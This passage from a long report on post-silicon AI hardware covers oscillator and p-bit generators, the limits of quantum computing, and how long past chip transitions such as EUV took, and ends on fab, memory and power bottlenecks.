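The couplings therefore serve the same purpose as the weights between p-bits. To generate an image, the machine starts the oscillators at random phases, which correspond to noise. The couplings pull the phases into a pattern, which the machine reads after a fixed time. A conventional neural network, called the decoder, turns the readings into pixels. Training adjusts the couplings until random starting phases lead to patterns that decode into realistic images. An ordinary diffusion model typically runs a large network 20 to 50 times to remove the noise, whereas the oscillators remove it in one continuous process.

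The start-up Unconventional AI released *Un-0*, an image generator of this type, in June 2026. It comes in two versions, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. The scores in the table come from Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*.

| Images | Simulated oscillators | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
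| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 16,384 | 6.74 |

More oscillators gave better images. Unconventional AI says the quality matches that of several well-known families of generators when they first appeared, but concedes that current ones produce better images with fewer parameters. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* makes a stronger claim, calling the results comparable to those of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

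All of this ran as a simulation on conventional computers. The company's founder, Naveen Rao, says the approach could eventually cut power use 1,000-fold. The Next Web calls that a theoretical projection and reports that the company had built no chip and given no date for commercial hardware. Krishnamoorthy's presentation for the company, *The next substrate for intelligence*, lists 1,000-fold efficiency as a five-year goal.

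Live Science attributes the expected energy saving to current that flows unobstructed around closed loops, but that can't be the whole explanation, because The Next Web reports that the design uses ring oscillators, in which each inverter uses *CV*² of energy per cycle. The saving would have to come from the couplings, which all act at once, while a digital simulation has to calculate a sine for every connection at every time step. Connecting every pair of 16,384 oscillators would take 134 million couplings, so a chip will probably need a sparser network. A 1,000-fold saving for the whole generator would also require its decoder to use less than 0.1 per cent of the energy of the model that the generator replaces.

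In Un-0, a small group of oscillators with preset phases pulls the others towards an image category such as shoes. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) points out that this kind of steering requires different couplings for each category, so a chip would need reprogramming whenever the category changes. The paper proposes keeping the couplings fixed and giving each oscillator one adjustable bias.

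### Comparing models that differ

An analog array can run a model designed for a GPU after some adaptation. P-bits and oscillators need a different model, so their energy per operation can't be meaningfully compared with a GPU's. The fair comparison is energy per result, on the same task and at the same quality.

Small differences in image quality can greatly change energy use. In the GPU measurements by Jelinčič and colleagues, a VAE with an FID of 17.9 used 41 times as much energy as one with a worse FID of 30.5. Comparing a new machine that makes poor images with a GPU that makes good ones could therefore show a 41-fold saving that comes entirely from the difference in quality. The choice of digital algorithm also affects the comparison. Early diffusion models use orders of magnitude more energy than a VAE, and newer methods cut the number of passes they need.

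*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) uses a compromise in which a GPU runs the unchanged neural network and a probabilistic computer makes the random changes to the image. This makes comparison easier, but the network uses as much energy per pass as before, so total energy use falls only if better random steps reduce the number of passes.

### What has run at the scale of language models

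No sampling or oscillator machine has yet run a language model of the size people now use. Fast random bits alone would help such a model very little, because choosing each token takes only one random number, after billions of multiply-accumulates have produced the probabilities. To help much more, the new hardware would have to take over that arithmetic.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) is the closest attempt. It presents small language models, similar to the transformers behind current chatbots, that use the average of many p-bit readings as a number. When a p-bit reads 0 and 1 about equally often, the average of *N* independent readings is typically off by 0.5/√*N*. Getting the error down to one part in 16 takes 64 readings, which use 0.13 picojoules at 2 femtojoules each. An error of one part in 256 takes 16,384 readings and 33 picojoules.

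Each output in Z1T has only four inputs. An H100 uses about 2.8 picojoules for four 8-bit MACs, so the p-bits would use clearly less energy at low precision and more at high precision. At 74 femtojoules per reading, the upper limit calculated for Z1, even 64 readings would use more energy than the H100's arithmetic. But the H100 also uses energy to fetch its weights, while Z1 holds them in place.

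Extropic trained Z1T models of several sizes with 4-bit weights and found that their error falls predictably as they grow, as it does in ordinary transformers. It estimates that Z1, with FPGAs handling the operations it can't do, would use less than a hundredth of the energy of an H100. MindStudio, a software vendor, says on its blog that a conventional helper chip uses over 95 per cent of the energy in the current test setup. If so, cutting Z1's energy use to zero would lower the total by less than 5 per cent, and most of the estimated saving would come from the sparser model and the FPGA. A fair test would run the same sparse model on a digital chip designed for it.

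Size is the other obstacle. Z1's p-bits have about 2.2 million connections between them. Even if each connection stored a separate weight, a model with a billion weights would need more than 460 chips.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, so 30 qubits have about a billion. Measuring the qubits yields only 30 bits and destroys the amplitudes, so having a billion amplitudes doesn't imply that 30 qubits could do the work of a billion-weight model.

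A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, so that a measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but they know of no comparable speed-up for the ordinary matrix products in a neural network, where many numbers have to go in and come out. Quantum operations are also linear, so the nonlinear step between layers needs extra qubits or a measurement.

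Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published the best-known quantum algorithm for linear algebra in 2009. It solves *N* linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of *N*, provided that the equations are sparse and numerically well behaved and the data is already in the machine. The solution is encoded in the amplitudes of a quantum state, so reading all *N* numbers takes at least about *N* runs, which cancels the speed-up.

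Loading the weights is an equally serious problem. If a reliable quantum operation takes 10 microseconds and loading a weight takes one operation, loading a billion weights would take almost three hours. An H100 reads that many from memory in under a millisecond. Each measurement destroys the loaded state, so the machine would often have to load the weights again. A quantum memory that supplied many entries at once would solve this, but nobody has built one at a useful size.

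Error correction makes quantum operations slow. Good physical qubits make an error roughly once in 1,000 operations, and long calculations need error rates millions of times lower. The usual remedy is to encode one reliable qubit in hundreds or thousands of physical ones and check them continually. The checks also reset qubits, which erases information, so the machine is still subject to the Landauer limit even though quantum gates are reversible.

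A quantum computer's slow operations can cancel its mathematical advantage. Grover's search algorithm, from 1996, finds one item among *N* in about √*N* steps instead of *N*. If checking an item takes one operation on either machine, a quantum computer that takes 10 microseconds per operation beats an H100 that does 2,000 trillion operations per second only on searches that last more than about two days. If checking an item takes 1,000 operations, the threshold rises to over six years.

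The case for using quantum computers is stronger where the data come from quantum physics. The amount of computation needed to simulate electrons exactly on a conventional computer grows exponentially with their number, and a large error-corrected quantum computer could avoid that growth. It could calculate how molecules and materials behave, and a conventional AI model could learn from the results. The model's multiply-accumulates would still run on other hardware.

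## How long earlier hardware changes took

None of the nanotube processors, photonic chips or sampling machines built so far is in mass production, and the dates their makers give are mostly hopes. Past hardware changes provide a check on those dates. Six that succeeded took a median of 18 years to go from first demonstration to volume production. Three other technologies worked in the laboratory, and two of them reached customers, but all three either lost to silicon or failed for lack of buyers.

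### From tubes to transistors to integrated circuits

A vacuum tube controls a current of electrons that boil off a heated wire, and the heater uses power even when the tube isn't switching. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts, or roughly 8 watts per tube. The transistor that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built at Bell Labs in 1947 needed no heater and could run on milliwatts.

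Transistors were sold in hearing aids before they were used in computers. A timeline by KLA, which makes inspection equipment for chip factories, lists a hearing aid in 1952, an experimental computer with 92 transistors at Manchester University in 1953, and a car radio in 1955. Early transistors were unreliable and often slower than tubes, but a hearing aid needs little speed and benefits greatly from using less battery power. Learning to make good transistors consistently took most of the 1950s.

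In October 1957 IBM's management ruled that the company would announce no new commercial machines based mainly on vacuum tubes. The IBM 1401, a transistor computer, reached customers in 1960, 13 years after the first transistor. IBM eventually made more than 12,000 of them.

The integrated circuit, which puts several transistors and their wiring on one piece of semiconductor, took only about seven years to go from demonstration to sales of nearly ten million a year. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Fairchild was selling them by 1961. In 1962 the average price was about $50, and the US government bought almost all of them, mostly for guiding missiles and spacecraft. By 1965 the price had fallen to about $8. The change was quick partly because factories already made many transistors side by side on a wafer before cutting them apart. To make integrated circuits,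 they left the transistors together and added wires.

### Three changes inside the silicon transistor

For almost 40 years the insulator between a transistor's gate and its channel was silicon dioxide, which got thinner with each generation. By 2003 it was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by Intel engineers, reports that this leakage grew about 100-fold between the processors of 2001 and 2003.

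The remedy was a material with a higher dielectric constant *k*, which measures how strongly a material's charges respond to an electric field. Gate capacitance is proportional to *k*/*d*, where *d* is the insulator's thickness, so an insulator with six times the *k* can be six times as thick and still give the gate the same control. Intel's research on such materials dates to about 1996, according to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008).

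For two years, charge became trapped in every insulating material Intel tried, so the test devices behaved differently each time they switched. Tiny gaps in the deposited layers caused the trapping. Intel solved that problem by building the insulator one layer of atoms at a time, but the resulting transistors were slow and needed too much voltage to turn on. The silicon gate caused both problems, so Intel had to find two metals to replace it, one for n-type and one for p-type transistors. According to Bohr and colleagues, the combination first worked in 2003, and volume production began in late 2007.

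By then Intel had little choice, because it had been unable to thin the old insulator at all between the 90 nm and 65 nm generations. The new process also added only about 3 per cent to the cost of a wafer, according to an Intel engineer quoted in Physics Today.

Fin-shaped transistors took longer. In a flat transistor, the gate covers only one side of the channel, so short channels leak. If the channel is a thin upright fin, the gate can cover three sides. Hitachi researchers made such a device in 1989, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started*.

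Development of the FinFET began in earnest in 1996, when the US military's research agency DARPA asked for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres. The industry was then using 250 nm transistors and generally believed it could not go below 100 nm. Chenming Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a manufacturable version in 1999. When people asked Hu around 2000 how long production would take, he said about ten years. Intel announced its version in 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), and sold the first chips in 2012.

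Fins were hard to make, partly because a fin has to be narrower than the gate is long, and fabs' lithography could not print lines that thin. Fabs learned to coat the sides of a printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two much thinner lines to use as a pattern. Chipmakers were pushed to adopt fins by leakage in flat transistors. To control it, they ran flat transistors at 45 nm on 0.9 volts instead of the 0.45 that the historical trend implied. Energy grows with the square of voltage, so these transistors used four times as much energy as they would have at 0.45 volts.

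The next step was to wrap the gate all the way around the channel. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Demos 256Mb 3nm MBCFET Chip* dates the first demonstration to 1988, a year before Hitachi's fin. Berkeley Lab (2025) notes that fabs still had trouble making this structure in the early 2000s. They now grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium, and fill the gaps with insulator and metal. The change was delayed both by this difficulty and because chipmakers didn't have to switch while fins still worked.

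Samsung (2022) announced initial production of 3nm chips with gate-all-around (GAA) transistors in June of that year. According to a headline in Moon's Korean press story, *Samsung Captures Both Size and Process with 3nm GAA*, this followed 17 years of work. 2022 is an early date to use for volume production, because TSMC, the largest foundry, only reached it with GAA transistors in late 2025.

The gains from these changes were modest. Intel's combined move to fins and smaller features halved power consumption. Samsung promised that its new process would use up to 45 per cent less power than its 5 nm process, which would make a chip up to about 1.8 times as efficient. A 100-fold gain would take nearly seven successive doublings.

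### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography prints a circuit by projecting the image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

*k*₁ × λ / *NA*,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k*₁ depends on the process. At a *k*₁ of 0.3, the best machines using 193-nanometre light print features of about 43 nanometres (their *NA* is 1.35). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which at an *NA* of 0.33 gives 12.

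Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light, and a dozen reflections leave about 1.4 per cent (Hecht 2023, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). A source that emits 250 watts therefore delivers about 3.5 watts to the wafer.

Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) image in 1986, with features of about 4 micrometres. The audience was sceptical. In the United States, Bell Labs researchers asked the government for money the same year. Their proposal got a harsh review, including a prediction that silicon circuits would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes many such verdicts, including one as late as 2005, when a keynote speaker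 predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

By 1990 AT&T had printed lines 50 nanometres wide, according to the abstract of *EUV Lithography*, but its light source was a synchrotron, a particle accelerator far too large and expensive to put beside every machine in a fab. Printing fine lines was only a small part of the problem. A fab also needed a compact light source, flawless masks, a suitable light-sensitive coating and mirrors accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, all working together for years with very little downtime.

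In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. The X-ray method held the mask just above the wafer and printed at full size, so the mask needed features as small as the chip's. IBM and NTT abandoned the method because they couldn't make good enough masks. Nikon dropped its electron-beam method in 2005 because it would have been too slow.

When the US Department of Energy cut its funding for EUV in the mid-1990s, Intel stepped in and led a consortium of chipmakers that committed $250 million to research at three national laboratories. ASML joined in 1999, and the consortium produced the first full-scale prototype. The consortium aimed to have a system ready for fabs in 2004, and that was one of many dates that slipped:

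| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A system ready for fabs (US consortium) | 2004 | 2013 | 9 years |
| Volume production (Jos Benschop, ASML) | 2006 | 2019 | 13 years |
| Production-ready tools (ASML, Nikon and Canon) | 2009 | 2013, from ASML only | 4 years |
| A 250-watt light source (ASML) | 2013 | 2017 | 4 years |

The light source took longest to develop. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that emits EUV light. The brightness of that light determines how many wafers the machine can expose an hour. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an account published by ASML, reports that 250 watts allowed 125 wafers an hour. In 2012 the source produced about 25 watts, enough for 12 or 13 wafers an hour at the same ratio. The big improvement came from adding a weak first laser pulse that flattens each droplet, giving the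 main pulse a larger target. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* describes how ASML reached 200 watts after several years of modelling and testing that idea.

While EUV was delayed, the technology it was meant to replace improved. ASML put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture of 193-nanometre machines. Fabs then printed each fine layer in several exposures. These improvements made EUV much less urgent as early as the 2000s, VerWey writes, but the repeated exposures eventually became expensive. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV, and fabs finally switched because of this saving. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's talk.

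Most of the money for EUV came late in its development, and demonstrating the idea cost a tiny fraction of the total. Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together committed $6 billion to ASML in return for shares and further development. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) cites estimates that the industry had spent more than $20 billion by 2014, five years before the first product.

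### The intervals side by side

These intervals depend heavily on the start date, so the table uses two. One is the first demonstration. The other is the first version close to the product eventually sold or, where no such version stands out, the start of serious development.

| Change | First demonstration | Near-final version | Volume production | Years from demonstration | Years from near-final version |
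| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors in computers | 1947 | 1953 | 1960 | 13 | 7 |
| Integrated circuits | 1958 | 1961 | 1965 | 7 | 4 |
| High-*k* insulator | 1996 (search begins) | 2003 | 2007 | 11 | 4 |
| Fin-shaped transistors | 1989 | 1999 | 2012 | 23 | 13 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 1988 | 2005 | 2022 | 34 | 17 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2006 | 2019 | 33 | 13 |
| **Median** | | | | **18** | **10** |

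Several of these dates are judgement calls. For high-*k*, counting from the first working transistors in 2003 would shorten the interval from 11 years to four but leave the median at 18.

The last four changes all fitted into existing silicon fabs. High-*k* insulators needed a new deposition step, and fins needed new patterning and new circuit designs. EUV needed its own supply chain, but a fab could buy one machine, use it for a few critical layers and keep the old machines for the rest. In each case, most of the factory and nearly all the software that runs on the chips stayed the same.

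Replacing tubes is the only success in the table that required new factories and largely new companies. It took less time than EUV, probably because tubes were so easy to surpass. No tube factory was halving the size of its product every few years. Since silicon took over, no logic technology that needed a different kind of factory has displaced it in mainstream computers.

### Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide and 3D XPoint

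In the 1960s IBM began work on superconducting switches called Josephson junctions. They switched in around ten picoseconds, far faster than the silicon of the time, and used very little energy. By the early 1980s the company was trying to design a complete computer, and the hardest part was a fast memory chip. Fixing the chip would have delayed the machine by about two years. IBM concluded that by then the lead over silicon would be too small to justify the project, and ended the programme in 1983. Around 1990, Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory ran a small computer made of Josephson circuits.

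Gallium arsenide seemed less risky because it is a semiconductor and works at room temperature. Electrons move through it about six times as easily as through silicon. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it for the Cray-3, which ran at 500 million cycles per second. In 1991 the only customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cancelled its order and bought a silicon machine from Cray's former company. Cray's new company installed one Cray-3 at a research centre in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995, after spending about $300 million. In 1996 a mass-produced silicon processor, the DEC Alpha, reached the same clock speed on a single chip.

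Gallium arsenide had two serious drawbacks as a material. It doesn't form a good natural insulator as silicon does, and its positive charge carriers are slow, so engineers couldn't easily build the complementary pairs of transistors that save energy in CMOS. The wafers were also smaller than silicon wafers and broke more easily. Gallium arsenide still found a large market in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones, where silicon was weaker.

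3D XPoint got much further. Intel and Micron announced this memory in 2015 as up to 1,000 times faster than flash, the usual storage chip, and Intel sold it from 2017 under the name Optane. It kept its data without power and wore out more slowly than flash. But a complete Optane drive took about 10 microseconds to complete a request, compared with 80 to 100 for a good flash drive, because the controller and the connection to the processor took up most of those 10 microseconds. A gain of up to 1,000-fold in the memory cell therefore became roughly a tenfold gain in the drive, consistent with Amdahl's law.

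That was still useful, but few buyers wanted to pay for it. Optane cost much more than flash, and flash kept getting cheaper as its makers stacked more layers of cells. The main-memory version worked only with certain Intel processors and performed best with rewritten software. Because sales were low, the factory's fixed costs were spread over few chips, which kept the price high. Micron, which said the underused factory was costing it more than $400 million a year, left the business in 2021. Intel followed in 2022, writing off $559 million of inventory. 3D XPoint was made in an ordinary silicon fab, which shows that a new technology can be easy to manufacture and still fail because too few people buy it.

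*The pace of progress, 4 years later* is a retrospective by a blogger who was optimistic about chip scaling in 2021. It places the end of 3D XPoint in a wider pattern, in which several new kinds of memory that looked promising at the time have "gone quiet" while ordinary memory has kept improving. The blogger now thinks that having ten candidate solutions to a problem helps less than it seems to, because new nanotechnologies rarely succeed.

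### S-curves and a moving baseline

The usual model of such contests is the S-curve, which the consultant Richard Foster popularised in the 1980s. It plots a technology's performance *P* against the total effort *E* that people have put into it:

*P* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*E* − *E*₀)))

Here *L* is the technology's limit, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *E*₀ is the effort at which performance reaches half the limit. At first, a lot of effort yields little progress because researchers are still finding out which problems matter. Progress then speeds up, and slows again near the limit. A new technology may have a higher limit than the old one, but it starts at the bottom of its own curve when the old one is already near the top.

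Until a new technology overtakes the established one, few customers will choose it on its general merits, so somebody has to pay for its improvement. Hearing aid makers did this for the transistor and missile programs did it for the integrated circuit, because they cared so much about one quality that they overlooked the others. For EUV, the future customers paid for development directly. Cray and IBM's Josephson group had no niche market to fund them while they tried to catch up.

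How long the catching-up takes depends on both technologies. Suppose the newcomer starts *D* times worse and doubles its performance every *T*ₙ years, while silicon doubles every *T*ₛ years. They draw level after

*t* = log₂ *D* / (1/*T*ₙ − 1/*T*ₛ) years.

The table shows the result for a newcomer that starts ten times worse. The 6.5-year pace is that of IBM's recent transistors.

| Newcomer doubles every | Silicon doubles every 2 years | Silicon doubles every 6.5 years |
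| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 years | 20 years | 6.5 years |
| 2 years | never | 9.6 years |

When silicon's performance doubled every two years, a new device had to improve at the same rate to avoid falling behind. If it did not improve, a tenfold lead would last only 6.6 years. Roughly this happened to IBM and Cray, which spent years working to turn a fast switch into a computer while silicon kept improving.

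The S-curve explains these cases well, but it is much less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows the limit *L* until a technology is close to it. People have repeatedly underestimated how far silicon could improve. In 1996 the industry thought transistors would stop shrinking at 100 nanometres, and it had been predicting the end of ordinary ultraviolet lithography since the 1980s. Anyone who invested in a successor because of those predictions would have been at least a decade too early.

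### How far the past applies now

The median is a weak guide because it comes from only six cases, with intervals ranging from seven to 34 years. Swapping one or two cases could move it by ten years in either direction.

Choosing the cases by hindsight is a more serious problem, because it leaves out most of the failures. If the three failures above count as changes that never reached lasting volume production, the median of the nine cases rises from 18 years to 33. The history of EUV includes four more failures: the X-ray, electron and ion methods, and a 157-nanometre process on which the industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Works in Progress. With those included, seven of the 13 cases failed, so the median case never reached lasting volume production. The 18-year figure is therefore an estimate of how long a successful change takes and does not measure the chance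 of success.

Choosing starting points in hindsight also lengthens some of the intervals. The 1988 gate-all-around transistor counts as the start only because the industry eventually adopted the design. Hardly anyone tried to manufacture it for about 15 years, since flat transistors were still improving. An industry that urgently needed a new switch could probably skip much of that wait, and for a technology with serious backing, the ten-year median is a better guide than the 18-year one.

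Demand for AI chips now brings in far more money than any of these projects had, which should shorten the wait for new hardware. The power of the EUV light source, for example, was stuck at a few watts for several years, then rose tenfold between 2012 and 2017, after ASML's customers invested and ASML bought the source's maker, Cymer. The first products made with EUV still came seven years after the 2012 investment, even though ASML had shipped a pre-production machine in 2010. Money can fund several attempts at once, but it does less to speed up steps that have to happen in sequence. Engineers had to fix one fault before they could find the next, and chipmakers then needed time to learn how to use the machine.

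AI demand funds research on new devices, but it also funds improvements to silicon. Chip buyers want more computing next year, and the surest way to supply it is to improve what fabs already make. New devices therefore have to compete with better-funded silicon. As a result, AI demand affects the date of a changeover less than it affects research budgets, and it could even delay the changeover for technologies that must be funded at a loss for a decade.

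Silicon's slower progress helps new device technologies. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that TSMC's improved 3 nm process used the same SRAM cell size as its 5 nm process, and that the industry's roadmap has moved one target for wire spacing from 2028 to 2033. If silicon doubles every 6.5 years, a new technology's tenfold lead lasts nearly 22 years. EUV benefited in the same way. The lithographer Chris Mack, who had once bet a sports car against EUV, told IEEE Spectrum that the slowdown of Moore's law might give it time to catch up.

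But chips can improve faster than their transistors. The same retrospective cites a rough estimate, made with the AI model Claude, that the energy efficiency of standard AI chips rose about 2.9-fold in four years at a fixed number format. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, with much of the gain coming from architecture. Against that baseline, a new technology that starts ten times less efficient and doubles its efficiency every 18 months needs about 12 years to catch up, rather than 6.5.

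The two medians give very different dates for the present candidates. Researchers made the first nanotube transistors in 1998, so the 18-year median would have put them in volume production in 2016. The ten-year median, counted from the first large working processors, gives 2029 for nanotubes and 2035 for molybdenum disulfide. The nanotube date looks too early, since no company has announced a fab for nanotube processors that could compete with current silicon. The 2035 date is more believable because TSMC, ASML and imec are already working on production equipment, though they hope to start mass production earlier, around 2031. Both new channel materials could go into largely conventional fabs. Superconducting logic and machines that compute with noise would also need new memory or new algorithms, and the only precedent for a change that large is the replacement of the vacuum tube.

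## What production at scale costs

A start-up can design and test an unusual chip for tens of millions of dollars. Making enough of them to change how much AI the world can run requires fabs that cost around $20 billion each and lithography machines that are already in short supply. The number of wafers matters as much as the quality of the device. If a new chip does a hundred times the work of a silicon one but only one wafer in a thousand is used for it, total computing rises by about 10 per cent.

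### From a pilot line to a qualified process

A laboratory can make a few hundred transistors and publish results from the best ones. A pilot line repeats the same steps on full-size wafers with production tools, so engineers can test whether the process works equally well every day. NanoIC, a pilot line that imec runs to develop chips beyond the 2 nm generation, costs €2.5 billion, which European governments and industry share. A line for larger features can cost much less because it can use older machines.

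As the process becomes stable, engineers write its design kit. Version 0.1, the version Yuanjiwei has released, usually relies heavily on predictions and lets designers experiment. By version 1.0, the kit's models should match measured wafers closely enough for customers to commit to a product. Even Intel, an experienced chipmaker working in silicon, took more than a year to get from version 1.0 for its 18A process, released in July 2024, to volume production in late 2025.

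Designers also need test chips. Every patterned layer requires at least one mask, and a full mask set costs over $10 million for the most advanced processes. A set for a process from around 2000 costs a small fraction of that, and several teams can share it, which is one reason so many prototypes use old processes.

An advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over three to four months in the fab. Engineers can try several variations at once, but they find out what went wrong only when the wafers come out, so they can act on what they learn three or four times a year.

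Much of this work goes into raising the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area *A* has none is

yield = e^(−*AD*).

The table assumes that a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 chips the size of an H100 (8.1 square centimetres each).

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an H100-sized chip | Cost per good H100-sized chip |
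| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | $750 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.7% | $19,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | $1.1 million |

A process can therefore be good enough for small chips and useless for accelerators. Spare units let a chip tolerate a few defects. Nvidia's H100 design, for example, has 144 groups of arithmetic units, but Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on. New materials produce far more defects than this can absorb. On imec's wafer of atom-thin transistors, 6 per cent failed, which on a dense chip would mean hundreds of millions of faults per square centimetre.

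A process also has to qualify, meaning that its chips have to survive accelerated ageing. In a typical test, engineers run 231 chips from three separate batches at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, and none may fail. Heat speeds up most kinds of wear by a factor of

exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ is the temperature in normal use, *T*₂ the temperature in the test and *E*ₐ the energy barrier that the damaging process has to overcome. For an *E*ₐ of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption in silicon, and normal use at 55 °C, the factor is 78. Six weeks in the oven then stand for about nine years of use.

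If *E*ₐ is only 0.4 electronvolts, the factor drops to 12, and the same six weeks correspond to less than a year and a half of use. Nobody has decades of failure records for nanotubes or molybdenum disulfide, so engineers would first have to measure *E*ₐ by ageing devices at several temperatures, and then probably run much longer tests. This work matters because nanotube transistors drift when warm.

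### Building and equipping a fab

In 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three Arizona fabs at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026). The whole project takes longer. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022. *TSMC Earnings Call* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October call, reports that the building is finished, workers are installing the tools, and volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027. That would be nearly five years after the announcement, even though TSMC was already running the process in Taiwan.

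TSMC's budget shows how much the industry spends on extending silicon. Its capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, according to the brokerage Longport (2026). TSMC first planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 and now plans to spend $60–64 billion. Zhang cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, compared with an analyst average of $75 billion. Zhang also reports in *TSMC's Q3 Net Profit Beats Expectations* that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from the usual four or five, and has pledged $265 billion to its Arizona site.

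These fabs all need lithography machines, and only ASML makes EUV machines. In 2024 it sold 44 of them for about €8.3 billion, or roughly €190 million each. Suppose a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and one machine completes 100,000 exposures a month. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month then needs ten machines, which cost almost €2 billion. The 44 machines sold in 2024 would equip about four such fabs.

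ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together the two steps would add 69 per cent. In October the company said that this would still fall short of demand in both years and that it was looking into expanding further (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Its customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (Radar Digital, 2026).

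A new transistor with features as small as today's would have to compete for the same machines that make today's transistors. A fab owner would find it hard to justify a production line for an untried material over one with customers waiting.

The largest buyer of a new machine may not use it until years after it is finished. In late 2023, ASML shipped its first High-NA system, which collects a wider cone of light and costs about €350 million. The system is an improved version of a machine TSMC already owns in large numbers, but Wei told analysts that TSMC will not start using it until 2030, when the technology should be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

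### Packaging, memory and electricity

A fab produces bare chips, which other industries turn into working accelerators. Some of those industries are also short of capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member countries on energy, tracks these bottlenecks because they limit how much electricity data centres can use. The figures below come from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026).

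| Item | Shortage or waiting time |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced packaging | Limited the supply of high-end chips in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Short until at least late 2027 |
| New chip factory | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. It takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and leading AI systems will need more than 1,000 gigabytes each by 2027, up from less than 150 in 2023. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory is enough for at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

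Packaging joins the processor, the memory and the wiring between them. TSMC can now mass-produce packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and it is developing versions nine and 14 times as large. New hardware would often need its own packaging lines. A photonic chip needs optical fibres aligned to within about a micrometre, and a superconducting one needs cables that carry data out of the cold without letting much heat in.

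The IEA repeated its warnings in November. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency, in its *World Energy Outlook*, expects data centres to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI hardware is straining power grids and equipment supply chains. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck.

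If Morales is right, energy-saving devices have become more valuable. A data center owner who can't get a bigger grid connection for five years would pay a great deal for a chip that does ten times the work with the same power. The memory shortage weakens this argument, because a faster chip also needs faster access to data. Only hardware with its own memory, such as a stack built on the chip, would avoid the shortage, and the makers of these stacks would still have to build the factories.

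### Compilers and ported models

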